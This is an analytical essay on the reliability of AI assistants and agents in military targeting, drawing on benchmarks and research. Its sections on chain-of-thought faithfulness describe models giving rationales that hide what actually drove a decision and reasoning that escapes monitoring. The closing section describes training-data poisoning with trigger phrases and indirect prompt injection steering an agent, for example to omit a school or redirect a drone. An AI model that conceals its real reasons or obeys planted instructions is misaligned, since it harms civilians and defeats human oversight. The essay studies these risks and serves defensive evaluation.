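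Defense One also quotes Vishal Sikka, a former executive of the software company SAP, who argues that a language model can perform only a limited number of operations per token and so must fail on tasks that are complex enough. This limit constrains an agent less than a chatbot, because an agent can run a blast calculation in a simulator.

### Logs and automatic checks

Software can check many steps as they happen and hold back a package if its imagery is too old, if its coordinates differ from those in the drone request, or if the agent never searched the no-strike list. If such checks caught three quarters of the errors at each step and the agent corrected them, the reliability of each step would rise from 98% to 99.5%, and that of the ten-step chain would reach 95%. Before the Minab strike, officials could ignore the warnings about old intelligence. A program that holds back the package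 is harder to ignore, although commanders in a hurry would probably want an override.

Agents can also leave better records than people do. A log can hold every query, every document returned and every photograph the agent requested, with times. An investigator can remove one intelligence report, run the request again several times and see whether the recommendation changes. Nobody can do this with a staff officer, whose memory of the decision may be incomplete. This is a strong argument for agents, as long as the armed force keeps the old model and data, which takes some discipline when new models arrive every few months.

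Recording an agent's reasons is harder than recording its actions. The Cipher Brief argues that software must log why it chose one course of action over another, and warns buyers against proprietary reasoning that they can't easily audit. A model can easily write such an entry, but the entry is also generated text and may not give the actual reasons for the choice. Scale itself warns that "a convincing rationale can mask manipulation or error" and wants assurance based on testable behaviour and independent verification.

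A full log is also of limited use to the person approving the strike. At ten seconds an entry, 200 entries take 33 minutes to read, longer than many reviewers will have. The log's main readers will be investigators and auditors. Fudan University calls for detailed standards on which tasks require logs of inputs and outputs, which high-risk recommendations must display sources and confidence levels, and which uses on classified networks need an independent audit. Even some members of Congress struggle to get full technical details of those classified uses. Without an outside auditor, most people able to read an agent's log would therefore work for the department that ordered the strike.

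## Accuracy tests of language models that summarise intelligence reports

An agent's log can show which reports it fetched, but somebody still has to compare those reports with the summary. Take another invented document from the Velin case, patrol report 417:

> At 06:10 a lorry driver told the patrol that a long vehicle, possibly a rocket launcher, had parked beside the grain depot overnight. The patrol did not see the vehicle.

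A model that summarises this report can make four different errors:

- It can invent a fact: "The launcher is carrying six rockets."
- It can cite the real report for something the report doesn't contain: "The patrol saw a launcher beside the depot (report 417)."
- It can cite a report that doesn't exist: "A second patrol confirmed the sighting (report 422)."
- It can lose a qualifier: "A driver told the patrol that a rocket launcher had parked beside the depot overnight (report 417)."

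The nonexistent second patrol may be the most harmful error, because it looks like corroboration. In the earlier example, a matching radio signal raised the probability of a launcher from 0.82 to 0.96, and a reader who believes in report 422 will make a similar adjustment without any real evidence. The omission of "possibly" is the hardest error to catch, because the sentence still includes the driver, the time and the place, so a reviewer who skims report 417 will probably be satisfied.

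### What retrieval fixes

When retrieval supplies report 417, the model has fewer gaps to fill with plausible detail, and it can copy a real report number instead of making one up. Software can also check every cited number against the list of fetched reports and automatically reject any that are missing from it, such as 422. Invented facts and citations of nonexistent reports should therefore both become rarer.

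The false claim that the patrol saw a launcher passes this automatic check because report 417 exists and the model received it. Retrieval can't prevent this error or the loss of "possibly", since both arise while the model is rewriting text it already has. It may even create more opportunities for wrong citations, because a model with 20 similar reports can attach a detail from one to the number of another. Qualifiers are easily lost because a summary has to be shorter than its source, and a sentence without "possibly" still reads as a fair account of the report.

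Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) found that models frequently add unsupported information or contradictions even when retrieval provides the documents.

### How often models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test from an independent benchmarking firm, measures whether a model admits that it doesn't know something. It has 3,000 factual questions in fields such as law, health and engineering, and a model loses nothing by declining to answer. The firm publishes a "hallucination rate", which it calculates as follows:

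wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, so it is much higher than the share of all answers that are wrong. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, answered 58% of the questions correctly, which leaves about 1,260. Its rate of 11% means it answered about 139 of those wrongly, or under 5% of all the questions.

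In late October the rate, which is wrong answers as a share of all questions a model did not answer correctly, was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Opus 5.5 had a net score (correct answers minus wrong ones) of 48, which implies that it answered about 65% of all questions correctly and 17% incorrectly. Its share of wrong answers across all questions was therefore about a third of the 50% figure.

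OpenAI's next models did worse on this measure. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol in November. The longer trend is still downward, since Artificial Analysis (2026) had reported in September that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. But an armed force that installs each new model within 30 days, as the Pentagon's January memo requires, may sometimes get one that guesses more than the model it replaces.

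Models answer this test's questions from memory, whereas a targeting assistant normally has documents to work from. The result matters most when the retrieved documents don't contain the answer. If an analyst asks who owns the grain depot and none of the reports covers it, a model that tends to guess may supply a name anyway. The test doesn't measure how often a model misreports a document it has been given.

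### Summaries checked against their sources

To test how accurately a model summarises, testers give it a text and look for claims in its output that the text doesn't support. In a 2025 project by Tamber and colleagues, the share of responses with such a claim ranged from about 6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to about 21% for Qwen2.5-72B. Those models are now old. Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, runs a similar leaderboard using articles it keeps private so that developers can't train on them. CodingFleet's secondhand copy of the 2026 results gives 12% for Claude Opus 4.7, which had done well at admitting ignorance on Artificial Analysis' test.

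The most demanding recent test, Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, uses legal work. Agents receive source documents and draft what a lawyer would, such as a report on which contracts a takeover would affect. The 120 tasks cover 24 areas of practice. Three models grade each draft against a list of criteria, and a separate check compares the draft with the sources. A draft scores nothing if it contains a material hallucination, which is an error that would mislead a reader on a substantive point. To get full marks, it must also meet every criterion.

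| Model | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 90.6% | 0.03 | 8.6% |
| Qwen4 Max | 91.2% | 0.36 | 9.4% |
| Grok 4.7 (xhigh) | 92.8% | 0.74 | 9.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 91.0% | 0.75 | 7.2% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (max) | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |

GPT-6.2 Astra, which often guesses from memory, made only about seven material errors in 120 drafts. A buyer who chose a summarising tool by its guessing rate could therefore reject one of the most accurate models. Meta's Muse Spark met the most criteria but made about 200 material errors. Its drafts would presumably impress a reader who judged them by how much they covered.

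The gap between Grok and the OpenAI models is relevant to the Pentagon, which replaced Claude on Maven with ChatGPT and Grok. On this test, Grok 4.7 made about 12 times as many material errors as GPT-6.2 Astra. The ratio may not apply to the Pentagon's use, because the test used contracts rather than intelligence reports and the Pentagon hasn't published which versions it runs. But the test does show that models users find equally fluent can differ greatly in accuracy.

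The low scores in the last column have another cause. GPT-6.2 Astra met nearly 94% of the criteria, but only 15% of its drafts met all of them, mostly because something was missing or inadequate. The best current models seem to leave out required points much more often than they make points up, and omissions are also harder for a reviewer to notice.

### Wrong and nonexistent citations

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested commercial legal research tools that use retrieval. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that didn't support it. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reports that the tools hallucinated on at least one query in six. The tools are at least two generations old, and newer ones would probably do better, but the tested tools already used retrieval, which vendors recommend as the cure for hallucination.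 HAI explains that errors can enter at any step, from the search to the writing.

Tests on news show a similar pattern. The European Broadcasting Union found that AI assistants misrepresented the news in 45% of the cases it evaluated, according to Voronoi, a data graphics site. In its own October 2025 report, the union found serious sourcing problems (missing, misleading or incorrect attributions) in 31% of answers. These were consumer assistants that searched the open web, which is messier than a curated intelligence database.

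Models also still cite documents that don't exist. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases involving AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from about 200 a year earlier. In one of them, a court ordered sanctions of more than $110,000 against attorneys who had submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations. The count is weak evidence of how often models fabricate citations, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers drafted with AI, and the rise partly reflects wider use. But the cases show that trained professionals sign such documents without opening the sources. Opposing lawyers have every reason to look up each citation in a court filing, but a target package has no opposing side, so a fabricated report number could go unnoticed unless software or a reviewer checks it.

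### Few tests use military text

Published measurements of these errors are far better for law and journalism than for military use. In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) observe that there is still little scientific literature on military uses. They tried Microsoft's Copilot, then running on GPT-4 Turbo, on a handbook, a passage from a handbook and a mission report. They judged that it performed well and kept the essential points when they asked for other lengths and formats, but its suggestions changed when they repeated a conversation on another day. The trial was informal, covered only a few texts and included no count of errors, and GPT-4 Turbo is long out of date.

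Intelligence reports differ from contracts in ways that could raise or lower the error rate. They are often short and follow a fixed format, which helps. But they also contain fragments, code names, several spellings of the same village's name and sources who contradict one another. A whole decision can also depend on the word "possibly" in a report, which is rarely true of a contract. Armed forces may have run classified tests on such material, but they have published no error rates.

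### What Directive 203 demands of a summary

American intelligence agencies already have a standard for judging this kind of writing. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2007 and revised in 2015, sets out nine standards of analytic tradecraft. Three of them bear directly on summaries:

- Analysts must describe the quality and credibility of their sources. Relevant factors include a source's access, motivation and possible bias, the age of the information, and possible deception.
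- They must express and explain the uncertainty in their main judgments, covering both how likely an event is and how much confidence they have in the basis for that judgment.
- They must distinguish the underlying intelligence from their own assumptions and judgments.

The directive also fixes what the words for likelihood mean:

| Terms | Probability |
|---|---|
| almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
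| very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely, probable | 55–80% |
| very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

A model that changes "likely" to "very likely" to improve a sentence's rhythm also changes the numerical probability it reports. "Possibly" isn't on the scale of probability terms, so a model that changes the driver's "possibly a rocket launcher" to "likely" adds a judgment that no analyst made. The safe course is to keep the original word and say who used it.

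Likelihood and confidence are also easy to merge. An analyst might write that an attack before noon is likely, then add in a separate sentence that confidence in this judgment is low because it rests on one intercept. The directive forbids combining the two in one sentence, to avoid confusion. A model told to be brief may well combine them anyway, or drop the statement of confidence.

To meet the directive, a summary of report 417 would have to include the time of the conversation, the word "possibly", and the fact that the patrol got the information from a lorry driver and did not see the vehicle. If the model inferred that the vehicle belonged to the 3rd Battery, the summary would also have to label this as an inference. A summary with all these details would be about as long as the report, so for a single short report it would save hardly any reading. Summaries that meet the directive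 save readers time only when a model condenses dozens of reports that largely repeat one another. The directive governs the agencies' analytic products. It is less clear whether it covers a chat answer to a planner at a military command, although the planner may rely on that answer in the same way.

The closest published test of whether summaries lose qualifiers used scientific texts. Peters and Chin-Yee's *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, looking for conclusions broader than the original, as when "the drug helped these patients" becomes "the drug helps patients". DeepSeek, GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones. All the models tested predate the current generation,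 and nobody seems to have repeated the test with intelligence reports. An agency could do so at little expense by taking a few hundred old reports, marking every hedge, and counting how many remain in the summaries.

### Forty statements in one package

Suppose a target package contains 40 factual statements, and a model gets each one wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all 40 are right is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%, so about a third of such packages would contain at least one error.

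The 1% is a reasonable guess, since Vectara's 12% would correspond to about 1.3% per statement if it applied to summaries of ten statements each. The legal test gives estimates well below and well above the 33%. If material errors were independent, about 6% of GPT-6.2 Astra's drafts would contain at least one, compared with about 52% of Grok 4.7's. Many errors are harmless, and if only one in ten would affect a decision about a strike, the 33% would fall to about 4%. For the European general whose side now handles 300 targets a day, that would still be 12 packages.

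Errors often come in groups, which reduces the number of packages they affect. At an error rate of 1% per statement, 100 packages of 40 statements each contain 40 errors on average. If the errors are independent, they affect about 33 packages. If a model instead confuses two similar depots and repeats the mistake in eight statements each time, the same 40 errors affect only five packages. Each of those five is badly wrong, but its eight false statements agree with one another.

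Spot checks are more likely to find an error when several occur in the same package. A reviewer who compares ten of the 40 statements with their sources has a 25% chance of finding the error if there is only one, and a 92% chance of finding at least one if there are eight. Spot checks only find mistakes that the model made. If the source itself is wrong, as the outdated record was at Minab, a statement that matches it will pass the check.

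### Tired analysts and unread reports

Defenders of machine summaries reply that human analysts also misread reports and drop qualifiers, especially at the end of a night shift. If so, machine summaries should be compared with what a tired analyst would have written or, since many reports go unread, with no summary at all.

This is a good argument, and a simple calculation supports it. Suppose 200 reports arrive overnight, ten of them matter, and an analyst has time to read 50. An analyst who chooses well might read six of the important reports and miss four. A model that summarises all 200 and misreports 12% of them would misreport about one of the ten important ones.

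Human error rates are harder to find than machine ones. Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* describes a Vals AI study that compared five legal AI tools with a control group of independent lawyers on seven tasks and found both strengths and weaknesses in the tools. Intelligence agencies could copy the design, preferably with analysts who have worked through the night. The available evidence suggests that people lose fewer qualifiers than models do. In Peters and Chin-Yee's comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in human ones. But experts wrote those human summaries, presumably with time to think, and defenders of the models consider that comparison unfair.

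An analyst who has skipped 150 reports can tell the commander that most of the night's traffic is still unread, but a summary that the model got wrong looks the same as the other 199, so nobody knows to go back to the original report. Machine summaries are therefore easiest to justify for deciding which reports a person should open, and much harder to justify when they go straight into the target package and nobody opens the reports.

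## Tests of whether a model's stated reasons are its real reasons

Suppose an assistant ranks a warehouse in Velin fourth among 60 possible targets. It writes that lorries have arrived there every night this week, and the three patrol reports it cites do describe the lorries. But the ranking really came from a database field in which an analyst entered "military" nine years ago, and the warehouse would have ranked fourth without any lorries. The paragraph is well written and contains no factual errors, but it isn't a faithful rationale. The reviewer will probably spend the available minutes checking the lorries and never ask how old the label is, although the age of a record was what mattered at Minab.

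A model can produce such a paragraph without any intention to mislead. It writes what plausibly follows the text so far, and recent vehicle movements follow a high ranking more naturally than an old database entry does. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes from a request to an answer: information can pass through the written reasoning or bypass it. When information bypasses the reasoning, the reasoning may look plausible and agree with the answer without representing the computation that produced it.

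### Deleting the label

To find out what a ranking depends on, a tester changes one input, runs the request again and sees whether the answer changes. If it does, the tester checks whether the rationale mentioned that input. For the warehouse, the tester would save the file exactly as the model received it and delete only the word "military". The retrieved reports must stay the same, because a fresh search might return different ones. Answers also vary from run to run, so a single rerun proves little. Twenty runs of each version might give these invented results:

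| Version of the file | Runs that rank the warehouse in the top ten |
|---|---|
| Complete | 18 of 20 |
| Label deleted | 4 of 20 |
| Lorry reports deleted | 17 of 20 |

The ranking depends on the label and hardly at all on the lorries, so the rationales are unfaithful if they cite only lorries. If deleting the lorry reports also cut the count to, say, five, the label might have led the model to treat ordinary lorries as military traffic. In that case the rationales would be incomplete but not false.

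Neither result shows that the warehouse is civilian, since the old label may be correct. The test tells the reviewer which evidence to check.

Asking the model whether it used the label would take much less work, but its answer isn't reliable. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier tests in which models wrote that they saw no hint in the question, although the hint had demonstrably affected their answers.

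### Hints in exam questions

Most published tests add an input instead of deleting one. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added biasing cues to prompts, such as an answer favoured by a supposed expert. The models' answers shifted towards the suggestion, but their step-by-step explanations didn't mention it. Anthropic's 2025 study, "Reasoning models don't always say what they think", tested six types of hint on models that write out long reasoning before they answer. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026).

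Young ran a larger version of the test on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, and then again with each of six hints that pointed to a randomly chosen wrong answer. One hint attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, and another placed it in a metadata tag. With the five text hints, the models switched to the suggested answer 10,276 times. Their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

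Of the hints, the metadata tag is most like the label on the warehouse, and the models failed to acknowledge it about 30% of the time. When the hint was that they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation, they failed to acknowledge it almost 65% of the time. This could matter for staff who ask an assistant to reconsider a ranking that is still visible in the chat.

These percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Anthropic's, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. Judging the same reasoning a different way raised the average across all 12 models from 69.7% to 82.6%.

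Newer models and training methods show signs of improvement. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did better than the older DeepSeek-R1, as did Qwen3.5-27B (68.3%) compared with its predecessor QwQ-32B (56.3%). *CRoS* (October 2026) describes a training method that makes models name the hint more openly. In its worked examples, the hint still leads the model to a wrong answer, but the model now acknowledges this in its reasoning, in one case after working out the correct answer. A reviewer could use that reasoning to catch the mistake, but a few chosen examples don't show how often models acknowledge the hint's influence.

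Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test is too strict. ("Chain of thought" means a model's written-out reasoning.) They argue that any explanation in words has to leave things out, so one that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than false. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. In some cases, asking repeatedly also made the model more likely to mention the hint at least once. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one small model mentioned it in at least one of 16 attempts about 90% of the time.

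But extra attempts made little difference when the hint was in metadata. If this holds for larger models, a reviewer may ask for the warehouse paragraph 16 times and find that every version is about lorries.

### One changed sentence in a loan application

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models a task closer to assessing a target package than an exam question is, because they had to read a file and recommend a decision on a job candidate, a loan or a university applicant. Software proposed features that might sway the decision and, for each one, wrote two versions of each file that differed only in that feature. A feature counted as a hidden influence if it had a statistically significant effect and the models cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

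The method found 52 hidden influences, most of which shifted the approval rate by two to six percentage points. In one example, adding a sentence about a loan applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision, although the applicant's debts and income stayed the same. The model's explanation treated the debt as an insurmountable concern in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other, and neither explanation mentioned religion. Like the lorries at Velin, the debt was real, relevant evidence that did not decide the outcome.

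To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues gave another model secret instructions to favour certain features. The method caught 85% of these planted biases and raised no false alarm when the model stated its bias openly. It can't find an influence that no person or model has proposed. In a military file, such an influence could be the order of the reports or the spelling of a village's name.

The results also varied by model, with Grok 4.1 Fast mentioning one race-related feature in 67.5% of its ordinary responses and GPT-4.1 in 6%. But Grok sometimes wrote that it had noted such a feature and considered it irrelevant, so a response can mention a feature without saying that the feature influenced it. All seven models are now old, and none of these studies used intelligence reports.

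### Reasoning, rationale and summary

A rationale written after the recommendation can't have caused it, though it may still describe the causes correctly. Reasoning written before the recommendation is better evidence of the model's real reasons, because it can influence what the model recommends.

A model may settle on an answer before it writes any reasoning. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal numbers, to predict whether the model would call a software tool. In some cases the probe could predict this before the model wrote its first word of reasoning. When the researchers altered those numbers to push the choice the other way, the model's behaviour changed in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. The reasoning then often justified the new choice. An agent's stated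 reason for requesting another photograph could likewise be a justification for a choice it had already made.

Reviewers may see only the final answer, which tends to reveal less than the reasoning. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both texts for words related to the hint in 10,506 cases where a model had followed it:

| Where the hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
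|---|---|
| In the reasoning and the answer | 32.4% |
| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would have learned of the hint in about a third of cases. The word search can miss paraphrases. The questions also asked the models to select one option, which gave them little reason to mention what had influenced them.

In the same kind of search, DeepSeek's two models had nearly the same rates in their reasoning, 95.5% for R1 and 97.8% for the newer V3.2-Speciale. In their answers, the rate was 72.5% for R1 but only 5.3% for V3.2-Speciale. When a newer model replaces an older one, reviewers who see only the finished paragraph could therefore lose information, even if researchers rate the newer model's reasoning as more faithful.

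Many interfaces display a summary of the reasoning instead of the reasoning itself. According to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), Claude's and OpenAI's developer interfaces return a short summary, typically written by a cheaper and less capable model, and Claude's full reasoning is about five times as long as its summary. The summarising model took no part in the decision. Its summary may drop a single mention of the "military" label in several pages of reasoning, and even a perfect summary will not mention the label if the reasoning never does.

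*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that about a quarter of recent papers that used a model's written reasoning treated it as an explanation of the model's answer, including 17 of 27 papers on autonomous systems.

### Tasks that need written reasoning

Written reasoning is more informative when a model can't do the task without it. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* tested this by giving models mathematics problems that were too hard for them, along with a clue that gave away the answer. Some clues were obvious, while others took several steps to decipher. Models often failed to mention the obvious clues. But in 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't use without written reasoning, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue.

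A separate model that read the reasoning could still detect the use of a clue in 99.3% of cases, with false alarms in about 4% of the runs that had no clue. Detection may be easier in mathematics than in targeting, because a correct mathematical answer with no derivation looks suspicious. In the targeting example, the model doesn't have to decipher the word "military", and it can cite the lorries as an apparent derivation. METR's result is more reassuring for a task such as using five conflicting intercepts to work out which battalion owns a vehicle.

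*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern using a probe that reads a model's internal activations. It compared how early the probe could predict the final answer with how early another model could infer it from the text. On questions that mostly required recall, the probe could predict the answer much earlier, so the model was still writing out deliberation after it had in effect settled on an answer. On graduate-level science questions, the other model's predictions kept pace with the probe's. The paper's measure of the mismatch, which is zero when the two sets of predictions improve at the same rate, was 0.417 for DeepSeek-R1 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227.

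More capable models can do more reasoning without writing it down, so fewer tasks will force them to show their working. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that, in UK AISI's mathematics tests, GPT-6 Astra solved problems without written working that would take strong contest students about 40 minutes, whereas earlier models managed only problems of about six minutes. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people oversee these systems are weakening. In September, Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reported that safety researchers had noticed Astra doing less of its reasoning in visible text.

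In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), the developer, OpenAI, also expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more intelligent, though it calls its measures imperfect. A model can probably rank 60 buildings from short database entries easily without writing out any reasoning. The reasons it gives aren't necessarily false, but reviewers have little ground for assuming that they show how it reached the ranking.

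The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that developers publish scores for the faithfulness of their models' reasoning and, other things being equal, avoid training the reasoning to "look nice". Military buyers could ask for such scores. The advice about training also applies to Scale's plan to adjust Donovan using user ratings.

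### What testing 300 targets a day would cost

Suppose a target package depends on 40 separate facts. Running the model 20 times on the complete file and 20 times with each fact deleted in turn takes 820 runs. At an assumed ten cents a run, the test costs $82 per target, or $24,600 a day for the European general's 300 targets. Testing the label alone takes 40 runs and costs $4 per target. An armed force could afford either test, though a classified network may not have enough spare computing capacity.

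Staff time would be harder to find. If an analyst needs ten minutes to read the results for each target, 300 targets a day would take 50 hours of analyst time. Ten minutes may also be too long for a target that appears during the current day's operations.

Twenty runs of each version are also enough to detect only large effects. A tester would need about 2,400 runs with a label and as many without it to reliably detect that the label raises the chance of a high ranking from 50% to 54%. Effects of that size are common in the loan and hiring files, so it makes more sense to look for them across thousands of old packages than in each new one. Arcuschin and colleagues spent about $5,000, or $97 for each hidden influence they found. An audit of target packages would cost more because they are far longer than the files in that study.

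Reading the model's internals could take less computation. To find the point where a model settles on its answer, testers can cut off its reasoning at every step and ask again, but *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) reports that this takes too much computation to be practical. A trained probe that reads the internals could detect that point more than 90% of the time in most settings. But customers of commercial models generally can't see the internals, and such a probe doesn't show which input led to the answer.

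Agents are harder to test than assistants because they choose what evidence to collect. Without the "military" label, an agent might have sent its drone to another building, and the tester can't rerun the case with photographs the drone never took. The tester can replay the later steps with the stored images, but this tests only how the agent used the evidence it collected.

### Officers also explain themselves afterwards

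The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* asks why anyone would expect language models to report every influence on their answers. People don't either, and *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) points out that they also rely on fast judgments formed by experience, and calls for a fair comparison. An officer may distrust a warehouse at first sight, find the lorry reports later, and sincerely name the lorries as the reason. It would be unreasonable to reject a model's rationale because of a fault that the officer's explanation shares.

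This is a fair objection to treating human explanations as the gold standard. It is a weaker defence of relying on the model's text, because the model's advantage is that testers can rerun its decisions, which helps only if they do so.

A model's hidden bias can also affect more decisions than one officer's, because the same model assesses every file. If an old label wrongly moves 4% of files onto the strike list, that is 12 of the 300 targets a day, or about 360 a month. Among 30 officers, some may give too much weight to old labels and others to lorries, so their errors partly cancel out, and colleagues may notice one another's habits. Officers with the same training can also share a blind spot, but probably less uniformly.

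The uniformity also makes the fault easier to correct. Once an audit shows that the model gives too much weight to the label field, a builder can remove the field or make the software print the label's date beside every ranking. Either change would apply to all future packages, while retraining 30 officers would take much longer. But the correction is reliable only for the model the auditors tested, so each replacement model would need a new audit.

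## Security studies of planted content that reaches military assistants

The nine-year-old "military" label on the Velin warehouse was an honest entry that had gone out of date. An adversary can also deliberately plant false text where a model will train on it or retrieve it, and needs no access to a military computer to do so. The model may summarise the text faithfully and cite it correctly, and the reviewer will still end up with a false belief.

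### Three routes to the model

Much of a model's training data comes from the public web. If a false claim appears there often enough, the model may repeat it, and the reviewer will have no source document to check.

An adversary can get planted content to an assistant more quickly through retrieval. Semantic search does not check whether a text is true, so a false story about a village can rank highly whenever somebody asks about that village.

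Planted text can also contain instructions addressed to the model rather than to a human reader, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. This can work because the model receives the user's request and the retrieved documents as one long text, and may treat a sentence in a document as part of the request. An attacker might use this to make the model leave a school out of its summary, or to make an agent send a drone elsewhere.

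### What a classified network keeps out

Outsiders can't edit the databases on a classified network, and an assistant without a live web connection can't fetch a page an adversary has just posted. The adversary also can't see the assistant's answers, which makes it hard to refine an attack by trial and error.

Planted content can still reach an assistant on a classified network through training, because commercial developers train their models on public text before the models are installed there. It can also get in through retrieval wherever staff import public material. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, lists social media and data brokers among Maven's sources, alongside satellites and the military's own sensors. Defense One expects public material to become more valuable once a war begins, since posts may hint at where enemy forces are moving. The Telegram message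 about a missile launcher in The Economist's example is material of this kind.

Any imported text can contain embedded instructions. Intercepted messages and captured documents deserve particular suspicion because the enemy wrote them, and their contents may be false even if they are kept secret from outsiders.

### How many documents it takes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data, each pairing a trigger phrase with gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the phrase and to write normally without it, but 100 documents were not enough. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text, so a larger training set gave little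 protection.

These experiments tested only whether planted documents could make a model produce gibberish or, in a smaller test, switch from English to German, so they don't show that 250 documents can plant a false fact. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) came closer to propaganda by planting a preference for one of two rival companies, such as Boeing and Airbus. The planted text was between 0.001% and 0.1% of the training data, and the models shifted towards the favoured company. Training the models to act as assistants removed more of this shift from the larger ones. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of it and one with 709 million kept less than 15%, though both are tiny by current standards.

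Graf and colleagues also estimated how often a comment posted on a public web page would end up in training data. Comments appeared on 3.4% of the pages they sampled, text extraction preserved 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of those survived filtering. Multiplying these figures gives a chance of about 0.13%, so getting 250 comments through would take roughly 190,000 attempts. The lowest dose in the company experiment was 0.001% of the training data. In a training set of ten trillion tokens, that is 100 million tokens, or two million comments of 50 tokens each, which would take about 1.5 billion attempts. It is not yet clear whether the amount needed to plant a belief stays fixed, like the 250 documents, or grows with the training set.

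How a planted belief affects a briefing also matters for target packages. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained models on real Facebook posts that reported more than 180 arrests for arson over Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had taken legal action against 183 people, but had charged only 24 of them over deliberately lit fires. The models asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with one of 36 after training on neutral text. When asked for a public briefing, they did so in seven of nine answers. They often repeated the false story without the false number. The posts made up 1.76% of the training text, a high share that is more realistic for a model that an armed force adapts on a small collection of text than for one trained on the whole web.

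In a separate experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on false capitals, such as Berlin for France. When asked directly, the models almost always preferred the false capital. But when a simple program used their yes-or-no answers to pick a capital from eight cards, false picks rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. Some models that preferred the right capital when asked directly still led the program to the false card. Further training on the truth corrected the models' direct answers but not the program's decisions. An armed force therefore can't clear a model for use just by asking it factual questions.

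### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected case of planted content is Pravda, a network of about 150 pro-Russian websites. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the sites only republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. A research group, the American Sunlight Project, warned that the network seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at people.

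In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims from the Pravda network, and they repeated the claims in 33% of their answers, according to Lawfare. A month later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues put 13 questions to four chatbots several times, and only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim (*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, 2025). Thirty-four answers, some of them among those 21, linked to Pravda sites, but only four used the link to support the claim.

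Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions and for not separating answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation. They also offer a different explanation for the links to Pravda, nearly all of which came in reply to questions about obscure details that mainstream outlets had not covered. In such a "data void", a chatbot's search returns whatever pages exist, so the chatbot may cite Pravda even if nobody has successfully manipulated the chatbot.

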